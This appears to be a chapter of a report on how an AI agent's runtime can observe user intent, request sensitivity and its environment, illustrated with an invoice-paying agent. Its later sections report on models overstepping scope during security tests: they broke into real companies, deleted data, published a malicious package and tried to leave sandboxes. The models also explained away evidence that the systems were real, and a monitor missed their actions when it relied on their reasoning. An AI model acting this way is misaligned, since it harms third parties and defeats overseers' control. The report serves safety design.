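The tests by Campbell and colleagues and by Uppaal and colleagues used single requests, and a monitor should be able to infer more from a longer record. Suppose 1 user in 10,000 is an intruder, and an intruder is twice as likely as an honest user to make each request in a session. If the requests are independent pieces of evidence, each one doubles the odds that the user is an intruder, which start at 1 to 9,999. After 14 requests the odds are 2¹⁴ to 9,999, or about 1.6 to 1. If an intruder is only 1.2 times as likely to make each request, the monitor needs 51 requests before the user is more likely to be an intruder than not.

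Both figures are optimistic, because requests in a session are not independent. A defender testing a system also sends a long run of security questions, and the tenth adds little evidence beyond the first nine. The evidence also arrives late, since the agent has already answered 13 requests by the time the monitor has seen the fourteenth. And a user can spread a harmful aim over harmless-looking requests in separate sessions or accounts, so that no single record contains the pattern. Linder and colleagues recommend looking across requests for this reason, but they don't expect it to catch every case.

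Records still help where the user can't easily start over with a new account. A manager at the firm has only one account, so the runtime can count how many times that account has paid the same new supplier an amount just under the approval limit. Claude Code counts its own agent's blocked actions and hands control to the user after three in a row or 20 in a session. A firm can include counts like these in an envelope as readable attributes, provided it doesn't relabel them "intent".

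### How philosophers and courts infer intent

People infer each other's intent without reading minds, so a defender of intent as an envelope condition can fairly ask why software shouldn't do the same. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe remarked in *Intention* (1957) that anyone who says what a person is doing has a good chance of saying something true about that person's intentions. A user who asks an agent to pay an invoice almost certainly intends the invoice to be paid, which is what the instruction already says.

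Anscombe's best-known example shows why purpose is harder to observe. A man is pumping water into the tank of a house, and somebody has poisoned the source. The man may mean to kill the people inside, or he may just be doing his job, and his arm moves the same way in both cases. To tell which is true, an observer has to learn what he knew, who was paying him and how he answers the question "Why are you doing that?"

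Criminal courts also infer intent from evidence. In England and Wales, the Criminal Justice Act 1967 allows a jury to infer that a defendant intended the natural and probable result of an act, but the jury doesn't have to, and it must consider all the evidence. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies this method to dual-use software. Supplying a program can be an offence if the supplier believes that somebody is likely to use it for hacking, so one supplier of a tool may be guilty while another supplier of the same tool is not, because their beliefs differ.

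An agent may be able to use this method, but it has much less evidence than a court. A court can spend months examining seized computers, bank records and messages to accomplices, and hearing witnesses under cross-examination. The invoice agent has a few lines of text and has to act before the payment is made. Guilty defendants are also far more common in court than hijackers are among the firm's requests, because courts try only people whom police and prosecutors have already picked out.

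An investigator can therefore establish next year that the finance manager meant to defraud the firm, and the firm may rely on that prospect to deter managers, but a later finding gives the runtime no value to compare with the envelope today. The law often doesn't require proof of intent when obtaining it would be too costly. A speeding conviction, for example, requires a measurement of the car's speed but no proof that the driver meant to speed. The firm's cap of £2,000 a day likewise applies to the amount, whatever the manager intended.

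### What a user's confirmation can settle

Users are the best authority on what they meant. If an agent asks a manager, "Pay £4,800 to the haulier's account ending 0417 today?", a "yes" confirms the manager's intent more reliably than any classifier could, as long as the manager reads the question.

People often approve dangerous commands when asked for permission. In a study reported by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, and one permission prompt in each session contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk. Because the commands were plainly dangerous, the study also doesn't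 show that the classifier is better than a user at judging what that user wants.

The way an agent asks for approval seems to affect how users respond. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work, though plans may need more correction than single commands. Even so, the invoice agent's user would probably review one list of the morning's payments more carefully than 40 separate prompts, especially if the list includes each payee and amount and anything the agent chose for itself.

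Asking a user to confirm an action can't establish that their purpose is honest. Someone who has broken into a manager's account will confirm a payment, and so will a manager who is stealing from the firm. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 tends to ask earlier than its predecessor what a requested item is for. An honest user's answer may help the model do the job, but a dishonest user can give the same answer. A recorded lie may later be useful to an investigator as evidence, but the runtime can't recognise it as a lie.

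Evidence of a user's purpose has to come from someone other than the user. A developer can require users to pass a trusted-access programme's checks, and a firm can require a second manager to approve each new supplier. The runtime can check whether the second manager approved, but not whether the two managers are colluding.

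## How far the sensitivity of a request can be observed

A firm might want its invoice agent to ask for a second manager's approval only when a request is sensitive, because approval takes time. "Sensitive" can describe an action, a piece of data or a topic. Paying an invoice is a sensitive action because the money is hard to get back. A colleague's salary is sensitive data. Redundancies are a sensitive topic, even in a request that names nobody.

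A classifier can infer a request's topic from its wording, but the topic is a poor guide to harm. A scheduling request such as "Move Dana's review, she's at the cancer clinic on Tuesday" reveals information about Dana's health. "How many days of sick pay do drivers get?" reveals nothing about anyone's health, although it concerns illness. A firm can use the topic to choose which requests to examine more closely, but what the agent should then do depends on the action and the data.

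### What a tool call reveals about an action

The runtime can often read an action's sensitivity from the tool's name and arguments. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's steps into those that call a reading tool and those that call a writing tool, which can send information elsewhere. The arguments add detail, such as whether a payment is for £40 or £4,800, or whether a message goes to a colleague or a stranger.

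Some tools are riskier than others even when no one intends harm. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) gave web agents 246 tasks on working copies of a forum, a shop and a software development site. Each task came with a chat or email thread that included private facts the task didn't need. Long messages have more room for such facts, and at least one of the models leaked one in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list.

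Legal effect is harder to determine from the tool call. An email that accepts a quotation may commit the firm to a contract, yet the agent sends it with the same tool it would use for a thank-you note.

An agent can disclose sensitive information just by opening a page. In one scenario in *AgentTell* (2026), a browser agent had information about its user's subscription plan and noted that it would not share this with a new website. It then opened that site's guide for customers on the plan, which revealed the plan to the site. A rule that checked only writing tools would have missed that click. Across the tests, agents wrote such a note in 1,383 sessions and still revealed the secret in 784 of them (56.7%).

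### The same bank details in two messages

The sensitivity of data depends on where the data is going. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical records, which a patient may expect to reach a physician but not a bank's loan officer. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explains this with her theory of contextual integrity, in which privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. Whether it does depends on five things: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared.

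Suppose the invoice agent drafts two emails that contain the same line, with the haulier's sort code and account number.

| | First email | Second email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The firm | The firm |
| Recipient | The firm's accountant | A customer asking about a late delivery |
| Subject | The haulier | The haulier |
| Type of information | Bank details | Bank details |
| Terms | In confidence, to check the accounts | None |
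| Appropriate | Yes | No |

A monitor that reads only the line itself must treat both emails alike. If it also reads the recipient's address, it can tell these two apart, but the address doesn't settle every case. If the haulier has asked the firm to pass on its details so that the customer can pay for a second delivery, the second email becomes appropriate even though its text and recipient are the same.

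Where the agent found the information can also matter. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that tells a man's manager that the man is talking to other employers. The disclosure is a breach if the agent learned this from the man's private calendar, but acceptable if it learned this from the transcript of a meeting the manager attended.

The runtime can read the sender and the recipient's address, and it can look up the recipient's role if the firm keeps a directory. It usually has to infer who the information is about. The terms on which the information was shared may exist only in a contract, a phone call or an unwritten custom.

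A check that ignores this context removes too much. In *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026), a separate model with no information about the task deleted sensitive items from three agents' drafts. The share of drafts with a leak fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share that contained everything the recipient needed also fell, from 63.3% to 22.5%. Instructing the agents themselves worked better. The three versions tested reduced the share of drafts with a leak to between 12.5% and 15.4% and made the drafts more complete. One version required the agent to state who the recipient was, and what it would be appropriate to tell them, before writing.

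### Labels and pattern matching

Many companies mark their files with sensitivity labels, such as "Internal" or "Highly Confidential". An employee chooses the label, or a rule applies one automatically. The label can trigger protection such as encryption, which Microsoft says stays with the content. Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels* explains that Copilot, the company's AI assistant, uses the labels that files already have, and that labels don't apply directly to what a user types or what Copilot replies.

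A label is therefore an attestation. The runtime can read it exactly, but the label's accuracy depends on whoever applied it. A "Confidential" label on the haulier's bank details would also be the same in both emails, so the firm would need a list of permitted readers to tell the emails apart.

Some data arrives without a label. Microsoft notes that Copilot doesn't recognise the labels that protect Teams meetings and chats, so text taken from a meeting chat carries none. Suppliers' emails won't have the firm's labels either. The firm has to choose a default for unlabelled text, much as a reader of an ODD has to decide how to treat attributes the ODD doesn't mention. If the agent treats unlabelled text as harmless, it may forward a supplier's complaint about a named driver. If it treats all such text as confidential, it can't quote a supplier's own invoice number back to that supplier.

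Data loss prevention software examines the content instead. An administrator chooses which patterns the software searches for in outgoing text, and whether it blocks the message, warns the sender or just logs the match. A payment card number, for example, ends in a digit that can be calculated from the others, so checking that digit rules out about nine in ten random strings of digits of the same length.

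Pattern matching gives a definite answer for information with a fixed format. Zharmagambetov and colleagues found keyword matching sufficient for card numbers, but used a language model to look for vaguer disclosures, such as someone's employer. Pattern matching would miss Dana's clinic appointment. It might also block an eight-digit order number, because British bank account numbers have eight digits too.

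### Harmless items that become sensitive together

When an agent combines several files, someone has to decide which sensitivity label the result gets. Microsoft's guidance for agent developers warns that, without an explicit rule, each team will decide for itself. A common rule is to use the highest label among the sources. *Copilot for Microsoft 365*, a practitioner's blog post, argues that this label doesn't always suit the combined content.

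Suppose the firm's budget holders can see that gross pay in the accounts department came to £61,400 in March and £64,900 in April. The staff newsletter says that Priya joined the department on 1 April and that nobody left. If no one else's pay changed, Priya earns

£64,900 − £61,400 = £3,500 a month

All three items are labelled "Internal", so a summary of them inherits that label. The summary also contains no pattern that the software would recognise as a salary. An agent asked why costs rose might do the subtraction itself and put the result in a report.

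The runtime can record which files the agent has opened and forbid certain combinations, but someone has to identify those combinations in advance. With 200 kinds of document, there are 19,900 possible pairs and 1,313,400 possible groups of three. The agent may also send the items in separate messages. A log of what each recipient has received would catch some of these cases, but the runtime has no record of what recipients have learned elsewhere. Someone who has read one of the facts in a newsletter, for example, needs only the remaining ones to infer something sensitive.

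### Knowing a norm and following it

Shao and colleagues tested whether models that recognise a privacy norm also follow it. They collected 493 inappropriate flows of information from American regulations, research papers and volunteers. They expanded each into a short story, and then into a record of an agent's work that stops just before the final message. They asked each model whether sending the information would be acceptable, and separately had it write the message. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the questions about the agent records correctly, but leaked the information in 26.4% of its messages. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 99.8% correctly and leaked in 38.3%.

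Every question in that test had the answer "no", so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. *MPCI-Bench* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) avoided this by using each image twice, once in a flow where sharing it was appropriate and once in a flow where it was not. GPT-4o still judged 88.5% of the flows in agent records correctly. But when it acted in the inappropriate flows, it leaked private text in 43.7% of cases and private visual information in 90.4%.

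*AgentDAM* also reports a gap between judging and acting, but its comparison appears to contain an error, because the agents' privacy score column repeats their task completion scores. Using the privacy scores from the main results changes the comparison.

| Model | Judged correctly when asked | No leak when acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.0% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.8% | 74.8% |
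| Llama 3.2 90B | 74.8% | 88.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.7% | 88.2% |

The gap is large for two models, almost disappears for a third and reverses for both Llama models. A model's answers about privacy therefore don't reliably predict its behaviour in either direction, so a firm has to test what its agent sends.

### Leakage rates in newer tests

Later tests use newer models and more realistic work. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) contains 125 office scenarios in which an agent finds facts the recipient needs mixed with facts the recipient should not see. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) had people mark which parts of agents' messages were leaks, and used their notes to guide automatic judges. Goel and Gurevych tested agents on a simulated personal workspace, and Guo and colleagues tested them on 11 simulated applications, including email and a calendar.

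| Test | Cases | Lowest leakage | Highest leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 125 | 15.8% (DeepSeek-R1) | 50.9% (Grok-3) |
| Goel and Gurevych | 117 | 13.7% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 98.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Tamber and colleagues, large models | 200 | 23.3% (GPT-5.5) | 41.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Guo and colleagues | 936 | 32.5% (Claude Opus 5) | 94.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

These figures do not estimate everyday leakage, because the last three tests were built from cases that had already made some other model leak. They are more useful for comparing agents within a test, provided the comparison also covers how much work the agents did. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate in its test but conveyed only 53% of the facts the recipients needed. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8% of Goel and Gurevych's scenarios, partly because it refused 41.9% of them.

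The software around the model also affects the leak rate. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of Guo and colleagues' tasks when it ran in Claude Code and in 43.6% when it ran in OpenClaw. Running each task five times raised the share of tasks with at least one leak by 4 to 19 percentage points, so a single clean test run is weak evidence that an agent won't leak.

Agents were best at protecting information with an obvious format. On average, the 12 agents leaked 17.1% of the protected card details and 84.7% of the protected personal preferences. Pattern matching therefore works best on the kind of data that agents already protect best.

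### How far people agree

An error rate for "sensitive" depends on people agreeing about which messages are sensitive. Tamber and colleagues collected judgements from 599 people, and two people who judged the same message agreed on whether it leaked 78.4% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck. In the training part of the data, annotators marked 57.6% of messages as leaks, and two people who guessed at that rate would agree in 0.576² + 0.424² ≈ 51% of cases. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to full agreement the annotators covered:

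κ = (0.784 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Shao and colleagues report 0.79 on a related measure, but their annotators judged one-line descriptions and could discard unclear ones. Agreement seems to fall when people judge whole messages, as the firm's reviewers would have to.

Disagreement between annotators limits the error rate that a firm can verify. Suppose every message has a right answer, and each annotator independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two annotators then disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). If they disagree on 21.6% of messages, e is about 12%, so a flawless monitor checked against a single annotator would appear to be wrong on about one message in eight. The firm could not confirm a stated error rate of 5% that way. Taking the majority view of several annotators helps if they disagree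 because of mistakes, but helps less if they hold different values.

A reviewer who checked 157 of Guo and colleagues' protected items agreed with 94.3% of them, but thought that an agent could reasonably tell hotel staff about a guest's preferences. Some of the 84.7% leakage of preferences may therefore be acceptable service. Agreement would probably be lower for ordinary cases, because the benchmark kept an item only if a language model objected to the disclosure every time when playing three people with different attitudes to privacy.

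Automatic judges also disagree with one another. Four leading models that judged the same messages had an average pairwise kappa of 0.47. When Tamber and colleagues gave the models people's notes on other answers to the same request, the average rose to 0.71. Agreement increased because the models had the same human opinions to follow, and a firm would have to supply those opinions itself.

### Dividing sensitivity between the runtime and an owner

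The firm can turn several parts of sensitivity into hard conditions for the invoice agent. The runtime can check the tool, the amount, the recipient's address, a file's label if it has one, and whether a card number is present. It can also block access to the payroll folder, which is safer than telling the agent not to use it. *GapLeak* (2026) found that web agents that lacked information for a task turned to sources they could reach but were not authorised to use. Manipulated websites then got the agents to disclose what they had collected. Telling the agents to use as little data as possible only partly reduced the leaks, and they completed fewer tasks.

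A firm can only estimate whether a draft reveals information about someone's health or includes more than the recipient needs. A separate model can make the estimate if the runtime gives it the draft, the recipient and the task. The firm should measure the model's error rates on the firm's own messages, have several people review each message, and state in the envelope how often the reviewers agreed. If they agreed on only 78% of messages, readers will know not to rely on small differences in the error rates.

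An owner, such as the finance director, has to decide which flows of information are acceptable. The owner can record most of these decisions in a grid of information types and recipient groups, with each cell marked "send", "block" or "ask". Six types and five groups make 30 cells. Supplier bank details might be "send" for the accountant and "ask" for customers. The runtime can then look up the owner's decision, as long as it has identified the information correctly. The owner also has to choose the default for unlabelled files and name the few combinations of information that need their own rule, such as payroll totals with a list of new joiners.

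Adding four groups of people the information might be about and three sets of terms would expand the grid to 360 cells, and few owners would fill it in carefully. The smaller grid leaves unusual terms to the people who know about them. If the haulier wants its bank details given to a customer, the agent asks staff, and whoever took the haulier's call can say yes.

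## How far an agent can tell which environment it is in

People can reasonably disagree about whether a message is sensitive, but a payments system is either live or a test copy. The firm's engineers can look up which one the invoice agent is connected to, and whether its network is closed to the internet. It is less clear whether the agent is still within its assigned task, though a list of permitted systems settles much of that question. In 2026, several AI agents and a number of driverless cars misjudged their surroundings despite having good evidence, even though attributes like these seem easy to observe.

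### Four security tests with an open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic had searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which the first search had missed, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

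In each test, the model had to obtain a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. An outside company, Irregular, had built all the tests. Anthropic's instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

| Model | What happened in the exercise | How the model described the outside systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | It accidentally made its target unreachable | Part of the exercise | It reached its usage limit |
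| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company | Real, but part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It came across a route to the internet | Simulated | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Simulated, and later real | It recognised a real company and stopped |

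Opus 4.7 downloaded and deleted a company's user data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model got into a security company's database.

"No internet access" is a measurable condition. Either Anthropic or Irregular could have tested every path out of the environment before the runs, or watched the network logs during them. Nobody had checked, so the condition was in effect only an attestation. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

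The instructions also did not specify which systems were in scope. On the permissive reading of an envelope, the models were allowed to use everything they could reach, and they mostly acted accordingly. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have prevented the incidents. However, unauthorised actions can also occur without a false statement about the network. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took such actions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

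### Evidence that the models explained away

Mythos 5 saw many signs that it was on the real internet. It wrote that a site's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet", and that uploading its package to the real PyPI would not be okay. One step later it was fairly confident that it was in a simulation. The reasons it gave were that it did not recognise the certificate authorities, which were genuine, and that the system clock showed 2026. When security companies' scanners installed the package, it took them for scripted actors.

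Anthropic then tested whether each model could have read the evidence correctly. It showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, without the rest of the run, and asked whether the evidence came from a real system.

| | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence read as real during the run | 1% | 31% |
| Evidence read as real by separate copies | 79% | 66% |

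The second column covers only the period in which that model was deliberately testing its surroundings, so the two models are not directly comparable. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the separate copies would call a simulated system real, so the 79% detection rate has no matching false alarm rate. Still, the gap within each column suggests that the information was in the record and that the context of the run changed how the model interpreted it. This problem differs from the stolen password case, where the two records are identical.

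A model told that it is offline has good reason to start by assuming it is. If such statements are wrong in 1 test in 1,000, and each sign of a real network is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, seven independent signs make a real network more likely than not. But a model that expects an excellent simulation may treat each sign as equally likely in both, in which case no number of signs changes its conclusion. In its July account, Anthropic defends the models on similar grounds, arguing that test designers add realistic details on purpose.

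The internal research model had stronger evidence than realistic detail that the outside sites were real. It found that they used genuine security certificates, which a simulated site could hardly do without the real site's private key. It explained this by supposing that something was intercepting the connection, but in one later answer it conceded that it had no evidence of interception.

Even a small probability that the target was real should have been enough for Mythos 5 to stop. If breaking into a stranger's system is 99 times as bad as abandoning an exercise unnecessarily, an agent should stop when that probability exceeds 1%. When researchers paused a copy of the run and asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, it answered 5%. Asked why it was proceeding, it lowered the figure to 1 to 2% or less. A threshold can't work if the agent lowers its estimate when the estimate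 would require it to stop. In exchanges like this one, Mythos 5 withdrew its admission of possible harm 56% of the time and stopped or scaled down its actions 7% of the time.

### Recognising a real system and carrying on

Recognizing that an environment might be real didn't reliably change what the models did. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's run from just before it committed to the upload, adding clearer signs that the network was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading by its original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

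Opus 4.7 had already recognised that its target was a real company. When asked during the run, it agreed that the company was real 89% of the time, but 75% of the time it also answered that it had authorisation. It reasoned that the organisers must have arranged for the company to take part. The table shows how often it acted against the company's system in replays with different information added.

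| Added to the record | Acted against the real system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Most of the remaining 23% only read pages or data. Whether the system was real was therefore the wrong attribute to monitor for this model, because its behaviour depended more on whether the system's owner had given permission.

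Reminders about the task's scope lost their effect quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three turns of its own work followed the reminder. A runtime could repeat the reminder before every action, though the model would still have continued in one replay in ten. A runtime can also enforce a list of permitted addresses, which doesn't lose its effect as the agent works.

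### What a single run can establish

A case report can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. Six of the 141,006 runs in the first search led to a break-in, but the miss rate has to be calculated from only the runs that had a working connection, including those in which the model stayed within the exercise. Anthropic hasn't given that number.

The internal research model shows how misleading one run can be. In July Anthropic expressed "cautious optimism", partly because its most recent model had stopped when it recognised a real company. Anthropic later replayed the run from that moment, and the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If each further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions in about 43% of replays (1 − 0.945¹⁰). If a model that fails to stop once tends to keep failing, the true figure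 is lower. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

A transcript cannot prove what a model believed. In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had described their surroundings as simulated in their written reasoning. By September it had concluded that this reasoning was biased towards finishing the task, and that it should not have relied on the models' own account. Its tools for reading a model's internal activity found weak signs of unstated doubt, but Anthropic does not treat these as decisive. The replays are better evidence about causes because they change one thing at a time, but they begin partway through a run that had already gone wrong.

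### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Road crews use signs and cones to show drivers that a lane is closed, but Waymo's driverless taxis have repeatedly driven past them. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

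Waymo gives two causes in the filing, without saying how often each applied. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Better sensing could fix the first fault but not the second, just as better evidence of a real network would not have stopped Opus 4.7. Waymo changed the software's recognition and priorities, updated all its driverless cars by 29 June, and resumed freeway driving.

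On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Its spokesperson cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" from recurring incursions into construction zones, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV also said these events followed the earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

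Waymo responded that the construction zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, and it also paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company called them "largely isolated incidents" and cites 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. Neither the DMV's count of closures that the cars entered nor Waymo's count of crashes gives a miss rate, which would require the number of closures that the cars encountered. The DMV wants proof of reliable detection before it lifts the ban, so Waymo may have to produce something like a miss rate.

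Waymo issued two more recalls later in November, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The recalls cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

Whoever plans a road closure knows about it in advance, so the car doesn't have to detect it alone. Waymo's summer remedy included operational changes to identify planned construction zones. For public safety incidents, California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes temporary no-entry zones that officials can send to manufacturers. Cars inside the zone must leave, and others may not enter. A car that receives the zone's boundary doesn't need to recognise cones to know the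 area is closed, but it still needs to recognise them when a crew closes a lane that nobody has reported.

### Stopping when the task can't be done

The mismatch in OffTopicEval's out-of-domain requests was there from the start, but conditions can also change hours into a long task, as they did when the internal research model's target shut down. Anthropic replayed that run with an added instruction that let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, by using a command and giving a valid reason. The model did so every time within four turns of finding its target gone. When the replay began later, while the model was already debating whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns only 40% of the time.

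The early version of Opus 4.6 recognised that it could not finish the task and tried to end it. The command failed because of a second misconfiguration, and the model tried seven more times. It had noticed the problem, as Hsu and colleagues' Profile would require, but it had no working fallback.

Anthropic also simulated these situations in two tests. In the first, the model could solve a security exercise only by going outside its stated scope. In the second, it could complete a coding task only by probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment it was working in. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model took a severely harmful action in the first test or tried to cross the boundary in the second.

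| Model | Harmful action in the security exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, but it took a harmful action in a third of the security exercises, so a firm can't assume that an agent that holds back in one kind of work will hold back in another. The rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because another model ran each scenario and tried to provoke bad behaviour.

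Training can make stopping more likely. Anthropic trained a partly trained version of Mythos 5 on additional tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, rewarding it only for accepting failure. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a ten-point scale where 1 is best, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5 scored 4.1. Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of the released model's training, partly because it worried that they made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake.

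### Telling a test from real use

In three of the incidents, Anthropic asked nine models, at the point just before the decisive step, whether the outside systems were real. In Opus 4.7's run, where the evidence was clearest, nearly all of them answered correctly almost every time. In the other two runs, the best model, Mythos 5.1, acknowledged that the systems were real about 65% and 79% of the time, while Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did so between 0 and 22% of the time.

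These questions measure only how often a model mistakes a real system for a simulated one, because every system was real. The simulated exercises can measure only the opposite error. In 76% of the runs in which Mythos 5 did serious harm, it correctly treated the whole environment as simulated. But a model that always concluded "simulated" would also be correct in every exercise, even though it would be wrong in every real incident. To measure how well a model tells the two apart, researchers would have to mix real and simulated cases that look alike and report both error rates, which is hard to do safely when the real cases involve other people's computers.

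Many training environments are simulations, which may push models towards concluding that they are in one. Anthropic suspects that its models lean this way when they are unsure. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs would not help much, since designers try to make simulations realistic.

The invoice agent does not need to work out whether it is in the test copy or the live system if its limits are the same in both. Asking before it pays a new supplier in the test copy will occasionally waste a tester's time, but an agent that relaxes this rule whenever it concludes that it is in a test will eventually relax it in the live system.

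### Checking the environment from outside

An independent program can test whether a network is closed by trying to reach a server that the firm runs on the public internet. To rule out an imitation server, the program sends a random number, which the real server signs with a secret key and returns. A valid reply proves that the network is open, regardless of what the agent has been told. If there is no reply, the server may be down, or this route may be closed while others remain open. In Opus 4.7's exercise, the model's own machine had direct internet access, so this test would have found the fault. The internal research model reached the internet through the machines it was supposed to attack, so a test from its own machine could have missed that route.

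Blocking all connections except those to listed addresses is safer than testing for open ones, provided the list is right. A list that identified Opus 4.7's fictional target by name might have allowed connections to the real company. A network check also can't show whether a system's owner has agreed to take part.

A monitor that relies on the agent's explanations is not independent, even if it runs on a separate computer. Mythos 5's reasoning that nothing was real led one of Anthropic's monitors to flag only about 1% of the model's actions. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. The auto mode classifier in Claude Code, which does not receive the agent's reasoning, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. It would have blocked only 7% of the internal research model's actions, possibly because the classifier's instructions allow ordinary exercises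 and that run looked like one.

The agent's own words can still contain evidence that its actions lack. The first monitor flagged the internal research model's run only because the model had written about the harm, and it flagged nothing when given the actions alone. Direct questions also help, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. When asked whether it was authorised to enter a real company's system, Opus 4.7 usually said yes, but when researchers asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that nobody had.

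A runtime could pause an agent when it expresses doubt that its environment is simulated, without ever relying on its assurances to let it continue. At action 81, Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings seemed real, and it published the package around action 1,400. The internal research model began testing whether the internet was real more than 100 actions before its first break-in. Opus 4.7 remarked that it had found a real website about 20 actions before it downloaded the user data. Pausing at the first such sign would have given a person time to intervene in all three cases. The number of false alarms this rule would cause is unknown, because models may express the same doubts in actual simulations. The rule would also miss an agent that never writes down a doubt.

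The firm can set up the test copy of the invoice agent with bank credentials that work only in testing. The bank then rejects any payment from the test copy, whatever the agent concludes about its environment. This protection fails if an engineer copies the live credentials into the test system. To catch that mistake, the runtime could attempt a one-penny payment to the firm's own account before each test session and block the session if the money arrives.
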